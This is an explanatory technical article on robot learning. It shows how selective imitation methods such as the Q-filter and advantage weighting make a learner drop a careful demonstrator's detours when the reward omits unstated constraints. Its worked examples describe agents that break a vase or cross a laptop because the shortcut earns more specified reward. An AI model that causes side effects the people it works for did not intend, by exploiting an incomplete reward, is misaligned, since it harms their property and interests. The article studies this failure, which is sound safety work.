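# Demonstrations that carry constraints missing from the reward function

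## Rewards, critics and selective imitation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Someone must first write a reward function, which scores what happens as a number. In imitation learning, the program instead records a person performing the task and copies them. Robotics researchers often combine the two, and many of their methods copy the demonstrator only where doing so appears to increase the reward. Such a method can discard the demonstrator's caution along with their mistakes.

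### Basic terms

A household robot has to move a full cup of tea from one end of a kitchen table to a coaster at the other. The state, s, describes where the arm, the cup and the coaster are at one moment. The action, a, is the robot's next movement. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. After each action the robot receives a reward, r. The designers might choose −1 for every step that leaves the cup off the coaster and 0 for a step that ends with the cup on it. The specified reward is the function that the designers wrote and that the robot trains on.

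The agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it also favours speed.

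The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E denotes an average over any randomness. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action, so nothing except the specified reward enters the calculation. In the tea example with γ = 0.98, the movement that sets the cup on the coaster earns 0 and has a Q of 0. The movement before it earns −1 and has a Q of −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1. One step further back, Q is −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. Values spread backward from the goal, and a longer route has a lower value than a shorter one.

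Most tasks have too many states to list, so researchers train neural networks to approximate these functions. An actor-critic method uses two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a), and training adjusts it until the two sides of the Bellman equation roughly agree on recorded experience. The actor is the policy, and training pushes it toward actions for which the critic's estimate is high. In the simplest such methods, the reward influences the actor only through the critic.

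### Why designers add demonstrations

The tea reward is sparse, meaning that it stays the same until the agent succeeds. Sparse rewards are easy to write but hard to learn from, as Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) explained in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*. An agent that begins with random movements must succeed by chance before it can learn anything, and this becomes exponentially harder as the task gets longer and the number of dimensions of movement increases. A robot hand that moves at random almost never closes on a block, so it gets no sign that grasping is useful. Designers can add intermediate rewards by hand, but these may lead the agent to a mediocre solution.

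Demonstrations offer a way around the problem. The plainest way to use them is behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded pair of state and action as a worked example and trains the policy to reproduce the action. The penalty for a mismatch is the cloning loss:

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Behaviour cloning alone does not use the reward and performs poorly outside the demonstrated states. A small error can take the learner into a state that no demonstrator visited, where further errors accumulate. Many methods therefore keep the reinforcement learning and add the cloning loss to the actor's training, so that the actor is trained both to raise the critic's rating and to stay close to the demonstrations.

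Under that combination, a cloning loss that never switches off keeps the learner below the optimum if the demonstrated actions are not the best available. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this. At the best policy, the gradient of the critic's rating is zero, but the cloning loss still pulls toward the demonstrator, so training cannot settle there. The paper also reports a test on a single-decision problem in which the action a is a pair of numbers with value −‖a‖². The best choice is (0, 0), and the demonstrations cluster around (2, 2). With a fixed weight λ on the value term and the squared cloning loss above, the resting point works out to (2, 2)/(1 + λ). That is (1, 1) when λ = 1 and (0.2, 0.2) when λ = 9, and no finite weight brings it to (0, 0). In the experiment, three standard forms of the cloning loss all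 led to compromises of this kind. "Best" in the theorem means best by the specified reward.

### The Q-filter

Nair and colleagues had proposed a remedy for the ceiling in 2017. They kept the cloning loss but multiplied each term by a switch, which they called the Q-filter:

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ]

The indicator 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For each demonstrated state, the critic rates the demonstrator's action and the action the learner would take there. If the demonstrator's action is rated higher, the cloning loss penalizes the learner for differing from it. Otherwise, the example adds nothing to the cloning loss. The rule is appealing because the demonstrations lose influence as the learner surpasses them, so nobody has to decide when to stop imitating.

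Nair and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The arm had to push a block to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or pick up a block and hold it at a point in the air. A person supplied 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. The team kept only those it judged mostly correct, though in the sliding task just 7 of the 100 succeeded. Each training step drew 1,024 examples from the learner's own experience and 128 from the demonstrations. The reward was 0 when the object lay within 5 cm of its goal and −1 otherwise. It did not depend on the arm's route, the force of contact or the state of anything else on the table, which mattered little because the simulation contained few other objects.

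Nair and colleagues compared their method with Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which learns from failed attempts by storing each one a second time, as if the place where the object ended up had been the goal. Their method also included HER, so the comparison shows what the demonstrations and the techniques for using them added. It learned pushing four times as fast as HER alone and sliding twice as fast, measured in time steps until learning levelled off. It also learned pick-and-place, which HER alone never did.

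Block stacking is harder because the arm must grasp and release several times before it receives any reward. For the taller towers, the team used a "step" reward that rises with each block in place. They also tried starting some training episodes from the middle of a demonstration, listed as "resets" in the table of success rates below.

| Tower and reward | Cloning loss with Q-filter | With resets added | Behaviour cloning alone | HER alone |
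|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks, sparse | 1% | 54% | not reported | not reported |
| 4 blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step | 49% | 50% | not reported | not reported |
| 6 blocks, step | 4% | 32% | not reported | not reported |

The figures for tall towers are fragile because the team ran each method only twice for four and five blocks and once for six. The filter's share of the gain is also less clear than the table might suggest. Without the cloning loss, learning was about half as fast on three blocks, and the learner never succeeded on longer tasks. Removing only the filter, so that the learner copied everything, slowed learning on three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers. Nair and colleagues suggested that the step reward carries more information, so learning depends less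 on the demonstrations and suffers less from their flaws. The results therefore strongly support using demonstrations but give weaker support for filtering them.

### Weights in place of a switch

A softer rule weights each demonstrated action instead of accepting or rejecting it. The weight depends on the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under its policy. A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average. The rule multiplies each term of the cloning loss by exp(A/β), where β is called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, an action with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of 2.72, and one with an advantage of −2 gets 0.14. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the second weight to 0.02, which nearly removes that example from the loss.

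*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) derives the formula by maximizing a new policy's improvement over μ, the policy that produced the data, minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from μ. The solution is proportional to μ(a|s) · exp(A/β), where A measures improvement over μ. Cloning the data with exponential weights approximates that solution.

Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, placed the on/off and exponential rules in a single family, with the 2017 Q-filter among the on/off rules. The family can be called selective imitation, because the learner imitates a demonstrated action only if the critic rates it well, or more strongly the better the critic rates it. Both forms remain in use. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that clones only recorded actions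 with a positive estimated advantage. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot garment-folding competition, uses the exponential form. Its author applied the weights when choosing which video frames to load, so training almost never uses a frame with a weight of e⁻². *Proximal Action Replacement* goes further by replacing some recorded actions in the cloning loss. Where the critic's slope favours it, the learner trains instead toward an action from a slowly updated copy of its own policy.

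Grigsby and Qi tracked advantage estimates during training on simulated control tasks and found that critics typically gave a negative advantage to more than half of the dataset, and sometimes to as much as 90%. These percentages do not carry over to careful human demonstrations, because the behaviour in the datasets came from other programs and most of the datasets deliberately included poor behaviour. However, they reported that many samples had a negative advantage whatever the quality of the data. Many estimates were also so close to zero that random error in the critic could determine whether an example counted as good or bad.

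### Why a critic overrides a demonstrator

A critic may rate a demonstrated action below the learner's because the demonstrator erred, because the critic is wrong, or because the reward is incomplete. The filter treats all three cases the same way because it uses only the two ratings.

Nair and colleagues had demonstrator error in mind. Their demonstrators dropped blocks and missed the target with the puck, and a learner is better off ignoring such mistakes. The equivalent in the kitchen is a person who fumbles the cup and has to start again.

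Wrong critics are a known problem, because a critic learns partly from its own estimates and is unreliable early in training. When Nair and colleagues trained an actor on demonstrations and then switched to reinforcement learning, the untrained critic ruined the actor in the first round of updates. In *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, Dimitrov and Spigler (2026) used a hand-built dosing program as the teacher for treating a simulated tumour. A clone of the teacher cured the tumour in all 30 test runs. Further actor-critic training without a filter reduced the cure rate to zero within 1,000 updates, even though the reward included a bonus of 10,000 for a cure. The critic rated the failed policy's dose above the teacher's in 96% of the states along the teacher's successful course of treatment.

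Dimitrov and Spigler describe this evidence, from one simulated model, as consistent with a critic-driven failure, not as proof of one. Q estimates the value of a single action assuming that the learner's own policy chooses all the later ones, so a low value for a correct dose may be accurate if a run of poor doses follows it. Even so, such a critic is a poor way to judge whether the teacher's whole course of treatment is better than the learner's.

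An incomplete reward produces the same override even when neither the person nor the critic is mistaken. Suppose a laptop lies open in the middle of the kitchen table, and the person carries the tea around it. The specified reward counts only the steps until the cup reaches the coaster, so the straight path over the keyboard earns more. A critic that rates the straight path higher has estimated the specified reward correctly. Keeping the tea away from the laptop is part of the true objective, which is everything the designers want, whether or not the specified reward includes it. More training data or a better critic would correct an estimation error, but neither would make the reward account for the laptop. The discussion from here on concerns incomplete rewards and assumes an accurate critic unless stated otherwise.

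## What demonstrators do that the reward does not score

Keeping the tea away from the laptop is an unstated constraint, a limit that the demonstrator respects but the specified reward does not score. Most tasks have many such constraints, and people follow most of them without thinking.

### Four kinds of unstated constraint

Hard safety limits cap a physical quantity such as force, speed or distance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) mentions a robot arm that should not collide with itself or nearby objects, and whose joints should not exceed certain torques. A careful operator keeps the arm within those limits, but a reward based only on how many steps it takes to deliver a block has no term for torque. The paper also includes a small simulated island where a robot that is not waterproof must reach a goal. At every step the robot receives its distance from the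 nearest water, and the designers want that distance to stay above zero even during learning. Two standard learning algorithms learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times because neither had a way to use that distance.

Courtesy and convention govern how people treat others who share their space. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that designers can reasonably reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but have difficulty rewarding it for making room for other drivers. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules but splashes people because it does not slow down for puddles. If the reward measures travel time, driving fast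 through the puddle is optimal. Similarly, a robot sent for coffee gets it sooner by going to the front of the line, whereas a human assistant would join the back.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of an avoided side effect. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. A person carrying the box walks around the vase. Afterwards, nothing but the box has moved, so the intact vase is the only sign of the person's care.

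Positive duties require an action rather than forbid one. A courier who sees someone fall on the stairs stops to help, so the parcel arrives late. In a smaller example, Amodei and colleagues want an office-cleaning robot to throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. Under a reward for speed, time spent on such a duty only lowers the reward. Duties also appear less often in demonstrations than the other kinds, because they arise only in particular situations, such as when somebody falls or loses a phone.

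### What an omitted variable is worth

Amodei and colleagues argue that a reward focused on one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over everything else. If the reward gives a vase no value, a robot that maximises the reward will break it to save a single step. Designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and designers may not be able to list every such accident in advance.

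Leike and colleagues built a test of this using gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each has a reward function that the agent sees and a performance function, representing the true objective, that it does not. In the side-effects environment, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and a box stands in its way. Pushing the box down gives a shorter route but leaves the box where the agent can never move it back. Pushing it right takes longer but lets the agent move it back. The performance function subtracts 5 points from the reward if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. If the careful route takes two extra steps, cornering the box earns 2 more points of reward but scores 8 points lower on the true objective.

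Leike and colleagues trained an actor-critic method called A2C and a value-learning method called Rainbow for a million steps each, over 20 random starts, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to earn high reward but disregarded whether the agent could move the box back. The team had expected this, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for a goal missing from its reward. They also noted that training does not correct a faulty reward function, because the agent loses no reward by leaving the fault in place. An agent that copes badly with a new environment does lose reward, so training pushes it to improve.

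### Why designers leave constraints out

People who write reward functions often leave out what any human helper would know. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function with a contract that pays a mover for each box carried across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover still walks around one. She reads an implied term into the agreement, because she could lose money, her job or her self-respect if she broke the vase. An employer can rely on law and custom to fill such gaps, but a robot trained on the same terms has nothing else to guide it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle household objects, includes a test of this kind of knowledge. The robot is told to put a white mug on a plate. It is also told that the mug has just come out of the microwave and that its body is too hot to touch. The robot passes only if it grasps the mug by the handle,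 which the instruction doesn't mention.

Some of what a helper would know depends on where the helper lives. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this problem emerged only after the product was in use in Asia. They add that designers can spot a side effect relatively easily if it stops the robot from finishing its job, but find it hard otherwise. The unstated constraints discussed here are mostly of the hard-to-spot kind, since the shortcut finishes the job early.

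In other cases the designers know about the constraint but cannot turn it into a number. A car's sensors can measure its speed, but not whether it was considerate at a junction. Contract lawyers have the same trouble with conditions that no court could verify. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the problem also applies to language models, because there are too many situations to enumerate and human values are hard to translate into rewards. Designers may also leave a term out to save effort, or because they plan to revise the reward later.

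Rewarding only the measurable part of a task can worsen performance on the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an economic result that teachers may neglect creative problem-solving if their pay depends on test scores, so a school can do better with a flat salary. They suggest that a car's designers may similarly need to weaken the reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperative driving has an effect.

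The remaining reason is that designers think a reward is complete but mispredict the behaviour it will produce. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) formalises this error. A designer starts with expectations about how often the robot should visit certain states, with a frequency of zero for forbidden states and above zero for states it must reach. The designer then writes a reward whose optimal policy, they believe, will meet every expectation. The reward is misspecified if any policy that is optimal for it in the robot's actual environment violates an expectation.

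A designer can therefore reason correctly and still fail because they misunderstand the environment. If they think the robot cannot jump onto a table, they will not write a penalty for jumping onto it. In one of the paper's test environments, the robot can use a movable walkway that the designer does not know about. Mechergui and Sreedharan also show that sometimes no reward function will work. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mixed them up. Every reward that looks right to the designer favours pressing the dangerous switch. The example only works if the reward is for pressing a switch, since a reward for reaching the safe state would still be correct despite the mix-up.

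Their remedy uses the reward to infer which states the designer might forbid. The program first solves the task in the environment as the designer imagines it. Any state that an optimal policy visits there must be allowed, or the designer would have rejected the reward. Any other state might be forbidden. The program looks for a plan that avoids all the states that might be forbidden and still reaches those it may be required to visit. If no such plan exists, it asks the designer about particular states. In tests on five types of grid puzzle, the program asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the type and size of puzzle, and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of an earlier method, which could not ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 on average. However, the program was given the designer's mistaken beliefs at the start and a correct answer to every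 question, and real designers would not provide either as reliably.

### How behaviour carries the missing information

That program needs to ask because a demonstrator may not visit a state for reasons unrelated to any constraint, such as the state being out of the way. A demonstration is more informative when the person passes up something that would have scored higher. Suppose the straight path over the laptop in the kitchen takes six movements and the path around it takes nine. With the reward and discount factor used earlier, the straight path returns −4.80 and the detour −7.46. The straight path is a shortcut because it earns more specified reward than the demonstrator's route by breaking an unstated constraint. The person gave up 2.66 units of specified reward by taking the detour.

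To infer what a person cares about from such a sacrifice, researchers often assume that people are roughly rational and choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Someone who cares only about the number of steps would then take the detour about 6.5% of the time. Someone who also assigns a penalty of 10 to carrying tea over a laptop would take it more than 99.9% of the time. Observing a single detour therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares about the laptop by about 15. This calculation considers only two explanations, but a person who misjudged the distance might also take the detour.

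If the laptop is in a far corner of the table instead, the straight path no longer passes over it, so both people behave identically. The recording then contains no evidence of the constraint, and the odds do not change. The constraint still exists in this second kitchen, but it is binding only in the first, where it forbids the action with the highest specified reward.

### Inferring preferences from an undisturbed room

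An environment can show that people have been careful in it, even when nobody recorded their behaviour. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (AIhub, 2021) gives the example of a visitor who finds a house of cards in a room and immediately becomes careful. Because the cards are still standing, whoever lives there has presumably taken care not to knock them down. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this inference into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

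A person called Alice has been acting in a room for some time. The robot arrives, sees the room as she left it and receives a specified reward, such as a reward for reaching a purple door. It also has a model of how the room works and a list of features, including the number of broken vases. RLSP assumes that Alice's own reward is a weighted sum of those features, r(s) = θ·f(s), and that she is roughly rational in the sense just described. The weights θ are unknown. The probability of finding the room in its present state, s₀, is the total probability of all the ways she could have produced it:

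p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over every history that ends in s₀

The algorithm searches for the weights that best explain the room, starting from a mild assumption that they are small. In each round it considers the histories that could have led to s₀ and gives more influence to the likelier ones. It then compares what Alice did in them with what she would have done under the current weights. If the current weights imply that Alice would have walked through the vase, while every possible history has her walking around it, the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the specified one, with a coefficient λ that sets the balance:

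θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives in small gridworlds. The first agent followed only the specified reward, the second added a penalty for any change to the room's features, and the third used relative reachability, which penalises actions that leave fewer states within reach than doing nothing would. The table shows which agents behaved as intended when RLSP was given Alice's starting state.

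| Test room | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, with a specified reward of zero | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward includes this | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
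| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits this | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's path | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent penalized for every change immediately broke the toy train to stop it from changing position. The relative reachability penalty avoided that mistake but treated using up a battery as damage, so the agent let the train run down. RLSP inferred from the one missing battery and the still-running train that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since the room was almost equally consistent with either preference. The battery and apple rooms show that the state of a room can be evidence of what to do as well as what to leave alone.

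In the last room, Alice walked from a corner to her goal without going near the vase. No sensible route to her goal would have broken it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase on the way to its own goal.

Shah and colleagues found that the algorithm avoided this vase when it was not given Alice's starting point and treated every starting point as equally likely. Some of those starting points put the vase directly in her way, and in those histories she must have gone around it. In the ordinary vase room, however, the same uncertainty weakened the inferred penalty, because many possible histories gave Alice no chance to break anything. The method also depends on considering histories that did not happen, since Alice never actually had to choose whether to go around this vase.

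The assumed length of Alice's stay matters too, and it affects inferences about prohibitions and tasks differently. If the algorithm assumes she stayed longer than she did, it still infers correctly what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. But it also infers that she has little interest in apples, because someone who wanted them would have picked more than two in that time.

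These environments were small rooms with hand-made features. A robot that already counts broken vases only has to learn how much they matter, but a designer who forgot about vases would probably not have supplied the count. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reduced the dependence on hand-made features by learning features from data and using neural networks to simulate backward from the observed state. Given a single state of a simulated running robot balanced on its front leg, the method learned to reproduce the balancing. This is evidence that the approach extends to complicated movements, but the experiment tested a skill and did not test whether a robot would learn to leave a vase alone.

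### Reason and opportunity

Behaviour reveals a constraint only where the demonstrator had a reason and an opportunity to break it. The far-away vase stays whole whether or not its owner values it, because nobody can reach it. This limit applies to recorded demonstrations as well as to the state of a room. Shah and colleagues give the larger example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but their actions did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer the preference.

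A lack of opportunity can also mislead an observer. Lindner and colleagues imagine Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An observer who treated the mess as Bob's choice would learn the wrong preference, and the room alone does not show how clean he would like it to be.

Even when a constraint is binding, demonstrations are evidence for it only in the circumstances observed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a mover who walks around a vase when carrying books might rightly knock it over when carrying equipment for trauma patients. A hundred recordings of movers carrying books would not show whether the rule is "never break the vase" or "do not break it to save a few seconds".

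The learner also needs a way to represent what it sees. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model infers which preference applies to the present task from several unlabelled examples of a user's earlier behaviour. It chooses from a list of all the possible preferences in the prompt. If a constraint is missing from such a list, the model cannot choose it, however clearly the user acted on it.

The arrangement of the scene therefore matters as much as the number of demonstrations recorded. The table that Nair and colleagues simulated was nearly empty, so even the most careful operator had little chance to show care for anything beyond the task, and more recordings there would not change that. Demonstrations can show how a person acts around the laptop only if it is placed on the straight path.

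## How an accurate critic discards cautious demonstrations

When the laptop lies on the straight path, the person's detour shows that they care about the laptop. But the detour earns less specified reward than the straight path, so selective imitation rejects it. A small example with whole numbers makes each step easy to check.

### A fork with two corridors

A delivery robot stands at a fork between two corridors that lead to the same goal. It cannot leave a corridor once it has entered, so its only decision is at the fork. The specified reward is +10 at the goal and −1 for every step, including the last one, with no discount. The left corridor takes three steps, but the robot breaks a vase on the way. The right corridor takes five steps and is empty.

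To the designers, an unbroken vase is worth 5 points. The specified reward has no term for it.

| Route | Steps | Specified return | Unscored cost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, breaking the vase | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A person who cares about the vase goes right every time. Whether the Q-filter uses that demonstration depends on how far the learner has got. Suppose the learner begins by waiting at the fork, which loses 1 point per step until the trial ends after 20 steps. Waiting has a Q of −20 and the demonstrated right turn has a Q of 5, so the filter applies the cloning loss and the learner copies the person. After that, the learner's action and the demonstrated one have the same Q, so the filter switches the loss off, but the learner is already doing what the person did.

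Training usually includes some random actions so that the learner can discover better ones. Nair and colleagues gave their simulated arm a 10% chance of taking a random action at every step. Sooner or later the robot at the fork turns left and reaches the goal in three steps. The critic's rating of the left turn settles at 7, and training moves the actor toward that turn. From then on the filter compares 5 with 7 and leaves the demonstration out.

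| Stage of training | Learner's action at the fork | Q of that action | Q of the demonstrated right turn | Cloning loss at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Wait | −20 | 5 | On |
| After copying the person | Right | 5 | 5 | Off, with nothing to correct |
| After discovering the left corridor | Left | 7 | 5 | Off |

Every rating in the table is correct. The robot learned from the demonstration how to reach the goal, then stopped following the demonstration once it found a higher-scoring route. Nair and colleagues intended this, because their demonstrations contained mistakes that a learner should stop copying. At the fork, the same behaviour leads the robot to break the designers' vase.

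When the demonstration drops out, the actor still trains to raise the critic's rating, which keeps pushing the robot left. The remaining four steps of the recording show how to walk down the right corridor, which the robot no longer enters.

### The general case

Let r be the specified reward and c the cost of breaking unstated constraints. A careful demonstrator maximises the total of r − c. Write R for a route's total of r and C for its total of c. The demonstrator takes the careful route only if

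R(careful) − C(careful) ≥ R(shortcut) − C(shortcut)

The constraint is binding if the shortcut earns more specified reward, so that R(shortcut) > R(careful). The two conditions together give

0 < R(shortcut) − R(careful) ≤ C(shortcut) − C(careful)

The middle term is the specified reward the demonstrator gives up, which cannot exceed the harm they avoid. At the fork, the inequality is 0 < 2 ≤ 5.

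The same form also covers people who treat a constraint as a limit and would not weigh it against speed at all. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a method for learning within safety limits from recorded data, uses the standard conversion from "earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost C below a threshold" to "maximise r − λC", where the multiplier λ rises for as long as the policy's average cost exceeds the threshold. The cost c is then λC. For an absolute prohibition, c is larger than any reward gained by saving steps.

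Once a learner has converged on the specified reward, it takes the action with the highest Q in every state. No demonstrated action can then have a higher Q, so the Q-filter is off everywhere. In most states this makes no difference, because a competent demonstrator also takes an action with the highest Q. The learner and the demonstrator differ only where the demonstrator made a mistake or where a constraint is binding. If the demonstrator made no mistakes, the filter prevents correction in exactly those states where the demonstration carried the constraint.

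The corridors simplify the example by preventing the robot from turning back, so the gap in Q at the fork equals the person's whole sacrifice of 2 points. On an open kitchen table, the robot could begin the detour around the laptop and then cut back across it, so the gap at the first sideways movement is small. The gaps at the separate movements still add up to the whole sacrifice, and a hard filter drops every movement that has a gap.

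### What the improvement guarantee covers

By the policy improvement theorem, a learner improves when it follows its critic. If, in every state, the action chosen by a new policy π′ has a Q under the old policy π at least as high as π's value V(s), then the return of π′ is at least as high as that of π from every state. The proof applies the condition repeatedly. Following π′ for one step and then switching back to π does not lower the return, so following it for two steps does not either, and so on to the end of the task.

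Selective imitation methods rely on similar results. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes from demonstrations and its own attempts. The method starts from a reference policy, which mixes the behaviour of humans and earlier versions of the robot, and raises the probability of actions that are more likely to improve on it. The resulting policy satisfies J(new) ≥ J(reference), where J is the expected sum of rewards.

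J includes only r. The change in the true objective is the change in total r minus the change in total c, and the theorem gives a lower bound only on the change in total r. When the robot at the fork switches from right to left, r rises by 2 and c rises by 5, so the true return falls by 3 while the theorem holds. In a different building, the shorter corridor might also be the emptier one. The same update would then be harmless, but the theorem would give the same guarantee in both buildings.

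A robot trained with reinforcement learning still avoids damage that lowers its reward, so the training does not make it reckless in general. It can even become too cautious. When Nair and colleagues removed the cloning loss from a task with four blocks, the learner placed one more block and then stopped. They attribute the pause to the risk of knocking over a block that was already in position, which would have lowered the reward.

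Amin and colleagues use a reward close to the one at the fork, with −1 for each step, 0 for a successful finish and a large penalty for a failed one. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and they count spilled coffee as a failure, so the specified reward covers avoiding spills. In one test, the team changed the definition of success to require that a folded T-shirt have its collar centred and facing up. They laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. Because the raters scored the collar's position, the robot learned to get it right without new demonstrations or human corrections, and it succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of training with 600 attempts each.

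### Soft weights

The exponential rule from *Advantage-Weighted Regression* never removes a demonstration completely. Once the learner goes left, its expected return at the fork is 7, so the demonstrated right turn has an advantage of −2. Its weight is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 at a temperature of 1 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 at a temperature of 2. A recording of the left turn gets a weight of 1 at either temperature.

The robot's resulting behavior depends on the mixture of recordings. Suppose 5% of them go left, perhaps because one demonstrator was in a hurry or because the data include the robot's own attempts. One round of weighting at a temperature of 1 multiplies the odds of going left by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share from 5% to 28%. If the next round starts from this new policy, the share rises to 74%, and a third round brings it to about 95%. At a temperature of 2, reaching 95% takes six rounds.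 A higher temperature slows the loss of caution but does not prevent it, as long as each round builds on the last. If no recording goes left, weighting alone cannot introduce the left turn.

On an open table, the detour's lost reward is spread over several movements. If two movements each have an advantage of −1, each receives a weight of 0.37 at a temperature of 1. The chance of completing the detour depends on both, so their combined weight is 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.14, the same as for a single movement with an advantage of −2.

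The weights also depend on the scale of the reward. If the designers multiply every reward at the fork by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the advantage becomes −20 and the weight at a temperature of 1 falls to about two billionths. Grigsby and Qi describe this as one of two practical problems with exponential weights. The other is the choice of temperature, which they found could move a learner from near-failure to the best published scores. On a simulated hopping robot, one variant scored 3,622 at one temperature and 26 at another. Because temperature can affect return this much, designers have good reason to choose the one that yields the highest specified return, which doesn't include the vase.

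Such rules remain common in robotics. *ALIGN* (2026) surveys methods that use learned returns, values, rewards or advantages to bias imitation. *OGPO* (2026) trains robot models that take instructions in words. It uses exponential weights partly so that the policy can leave the demonstrated paths when another action makes better progress. It also keeps an unweighted cloning term on successful demonstrations to keep the robot's movements feasible and matched to its instructions.

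A plain term of this kind would reduce the effect at the fork. Adding it at half strength would raise the weight of the right turn from 0.14 to 0.64 and that of the left turn from 1 to 1.5, so a careful recording would count for 43% as much as a hasty one. The term still would not favor the careful recording, because both recordings successfully reach the goal.

### A tolerance margin

A designer can also loosen the hard filter so that it keeps demonstrations the critic rates slightly below the learner's own action. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, did this for robots that share control with a human operator. Their tasks included pushing a block across a table and driving a real robot through a partly closed door. The modified filter applies the cloning loss where

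Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε |Q(s, π(s))|

Here a is the demonstrated action and ε is the width of the margin, as a fraction of the learner's own rating. The value of ε was 0.02 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot. With a margin of zero, the filter removed most of the demonstration data from the cloning loss and the robot learned block pushing more slowly.

At the fork, the learner's rating of 7 gives a threshold of 6.86 with the smaller margin and 6.3 with the larger one. The right turn, which is the careful detour, is rated 5, so the filter discards it in both cases. The filter would keep it only if ε exceeded 2/7, or about 0.29. A margin that wide would also keep behaviour that nobody wants. If a demonstrator paused at the fork for one step for no reason, the critic would rate that pause at −1 + 7 = 6, which is higher than the detour's rating.

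Because the margin is a fraction of Q, its width also depends on parts of the reward unrelated to the vase. For example, the goal bonus can change while the vase, the corridors and the person's reasons stay the same. If the bonus rises from 10 to 200, the two routes return 197 and 195, and a 2% margin now keeps the right turn. If it falls from 10 to 3, they return 0 and −2, and the margin is zero for any ε.

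A designer could set a fixed margin in points, but would still have to choose its size. A five-point margin would allow every detour worth making for this vase, but an object worth 50 points would need a 50-point margin. Choosing correctly requires knowing the object's unscored value, and a designer who knew that value could put it in the reward.

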